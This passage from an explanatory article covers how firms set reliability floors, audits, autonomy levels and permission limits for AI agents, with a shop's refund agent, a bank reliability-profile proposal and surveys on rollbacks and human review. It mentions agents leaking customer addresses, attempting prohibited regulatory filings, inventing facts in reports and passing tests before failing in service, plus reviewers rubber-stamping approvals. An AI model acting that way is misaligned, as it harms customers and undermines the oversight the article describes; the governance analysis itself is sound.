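The shop also needs rules for narrowing permissions. If the agent leaks even one address, the shop should immediately restrict it to making suggestions. For ordinary errors, the shop could audit 300 randomly chosen refunds a month. An agent with a 1% failure rate would make seven or more errors in that sample only about 3% of the time, so seven errors would be a reasonable threshold for withdrawing a permission. If the failure rate had risen to 3%, the audit would find at least seven errors about 80% of the time. By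 then the shop would have made about 60 wrong refunds that month instead of 20, so it still needs spending limits.

A company can prepare well and still have to withdraw an agent. *Three in four large enterprises have rolled back AI agents* describes a survey by Sinch, a communications company, of 2,527 senior decision-makers. In the survey, 74% of enterprises had rolled back or shut down a customer-facing agent after launch. Among those with the most mature governance, the figure was 81%, perhaps because they notice more failures or run more agents.

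### Reliability profiles for banks

Banks may eventually have a standard form for this kind of evidence. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026), a working draft from September, proposes a profile for each agent a bank uses. The non-profit MLCommons sponsors the project. Hsu is a former acting US Comptroller of the Currency, a senior bank regulator.

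A profile describes one deployment, including its model, scaffold, tools and credentials. It lists the agent's level of autonomy on a scale from T0 (no actions) to T4 (no approval at the time of action), the work the agent is meant for, the actions it may and may not take, and the controls around it. Hsu and colleagues sort actions into twelve classes, largely by how hard they are to reverse. For example, drafting a memo is fully reversible, while releasing a wire transfer is not.

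One of their examples is an agent that investigates alerts about possible financial crime. It can read transaction histories, draft a report and recommend what to do, but an analyst has to approve the outcome. Its floors include no attempts to file with regulators, no invented facts in a report, and a minimum rate of recognizing cases outside its job. The profile expires after one month, or sooner if the bank materially changes the model, the tools or the controls.

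Hsu and colleagues keep these floors separate rather than combining the results into one score. An agent that fails a safety floor gets no profile, even if its average performance is high. The Princeton group keeps only its safety score separate.

An agent's level of autonomy depends on how people actually review its actions, not just on what the bank declares. At level T2, a person must approve every material action. If the approval logs show that people approve everything by reflex, Hsu and colleagues would classify the agent as T3. They suggest planting harmless but incorrect proposals to see whether reviewers catch them.

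They also give two reasons why more autonomy doesn't always mean more risk. An agent that can only read data may be safer with no supervision than an assistant that drafts a wire transfer for one-click approval. And an agent that stops safely when something goes wrong may be safer than one that relies on an inattentive person to take over. The Princeton rule that requirements should rise with autonomy is sound for agents doing the same work, but the possible harm from each action also matters.

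The proposal's main gap is that Hsu and colleagues leave open how many runs a test needs. Meeting a floor of "no attempted prohibited filing" is weak evidence after ten runs and strong evidence after 3,000. Because of the one-month limit, a bank might have to repeat thousands of runs every month for each agent, which would be expensive. Hsu and colleagues plan to reduce costs by letting banks describe low-risk agents without testing them, and by letting agents built on a shared platform rely on one assessment of its controls. The next step is to compile profiles for real deployments and see whether the profiles affect decisions.

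### What companies do

In a July 2025 survey of 603 business and technology leaders, reported by Fortune (2025), 43% trusted agents only with limited or routine operational tasks. Workato and Amazon Web Services, which sell automation and cloud services, sponsored the research.

More recent figures come from *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026), on the technology news site VentureBeat. In August 2026, 56% of companies with autonomous agents allowed some changes to live systems on automated test results alone, or planned to within a year, down from 75% in July. The share that expected to keep human review rose from 20% to 42%.

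Both surveys were small. The August survey had 140 respondents, about 118 of them at companies that use autonomous agents. The July survey covered 108 companies, according to the consultancy Renascence. If a similar share of those used agents, the July figure is based on about 90 companies. If both samples were random, the 19-point drop would have a margin of error of about 13 points, so chance alone would be unlikely to explain it.

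The samples were not random, though. VentureBeat surveyed a separate, self-selected group of readers and panel members each month. Final purchasing decision-makers rose from 44% of respondents in July to 53% in August, but this can't explain the drop. They were more willing than average to skip human review in both months, so having more of them should have raised the August figure. The share of them willing to skip it fell from 88% to 61%.

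VentureBeat's *The agent evaluation gap* (2026) reports that two thirds of the 157 companies surveyed in June allowed or planned such changes. That figure seems to include companies without autonomous agents, and the equivalent for August is 47%. Other differences between the two samples are harder to rule out. The share using OpenAI's evaluation tools rose from 31% to 59% in the same month, which is suspiciously large if the samples contained similar companies. The surveys are therefore weak evidence that companies in general became more cautious over the summer.

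The August answers show some companies widening permissions by type of action. Of the companies with autonomous agents, 32% already allowed unreviewed changes, but only for specific low-risk agents or changes.

Many respondents also had reason to distrust their tests. Of those that test agents before launch, 61% had in the past year seen at least one agent or AI feature pass and then cause a failure that customers noticed. This isn't a failure rate, because a company that launches 50 features is much more likely to have one such failure than a company that launches two. It does show that monitoring should continue after an agent passes its tests.

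### The cost of strict floors

Strict reliability floors can keep a useful agent out of service for a long time. A shop with 100 refund requests a day can collect 300 trials in three days and 3,000 in a month. A shop with 100 requests a month would need three months to collect 300 trials and two and a half years to collect 3,000, and by then it would probably want a newer model and have to start again. For rare kinds of work, a team can't realistically show 99.9% reliability from live requests, so it has to rely on simulations, accept a lower floor or keep a person in charge.

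Companies also rarely give this kind of test to the people an agent would replace. Suppose the shop's clerks get 3% of refunds wrong and the agent gets 1.5% wrong. The agent will almost certainly miss a 99% floor, but without it the shop gets about 30 more refunds wrong each month. Few clerks would meet a 99.9% floor, judging by the research METR cites on how often people fail trivial tasks.

There is good reason to measure the clerks' error rate before choosing a reliability floor for the agent. The shop would need to check about 1,500 refunds from the clerks and 1,500 from the agent to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between error rates of 3% and 1.5%. Even if the rates are equal, the agent can be riskier, because a clerk who misunderstands the 30-day rule gets only their own cases wrong, while an agent with the same misunderstanding applies it to every customer until someone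 notices.

The shop could reasonably lower its reliability floor for ordinary refunds to match the clerks' record, because its spending limits cap the losses, but it has much less reason to relax the rule against leaking addresses. The agent can suggest refunds for a clerk to review until it meets the floor, so a strict floor delays only the savings from removing that review. The size of those savings depends on how long a clerk takes to check a refund, which could be ten seconds or as long as doing the refund from scratch.
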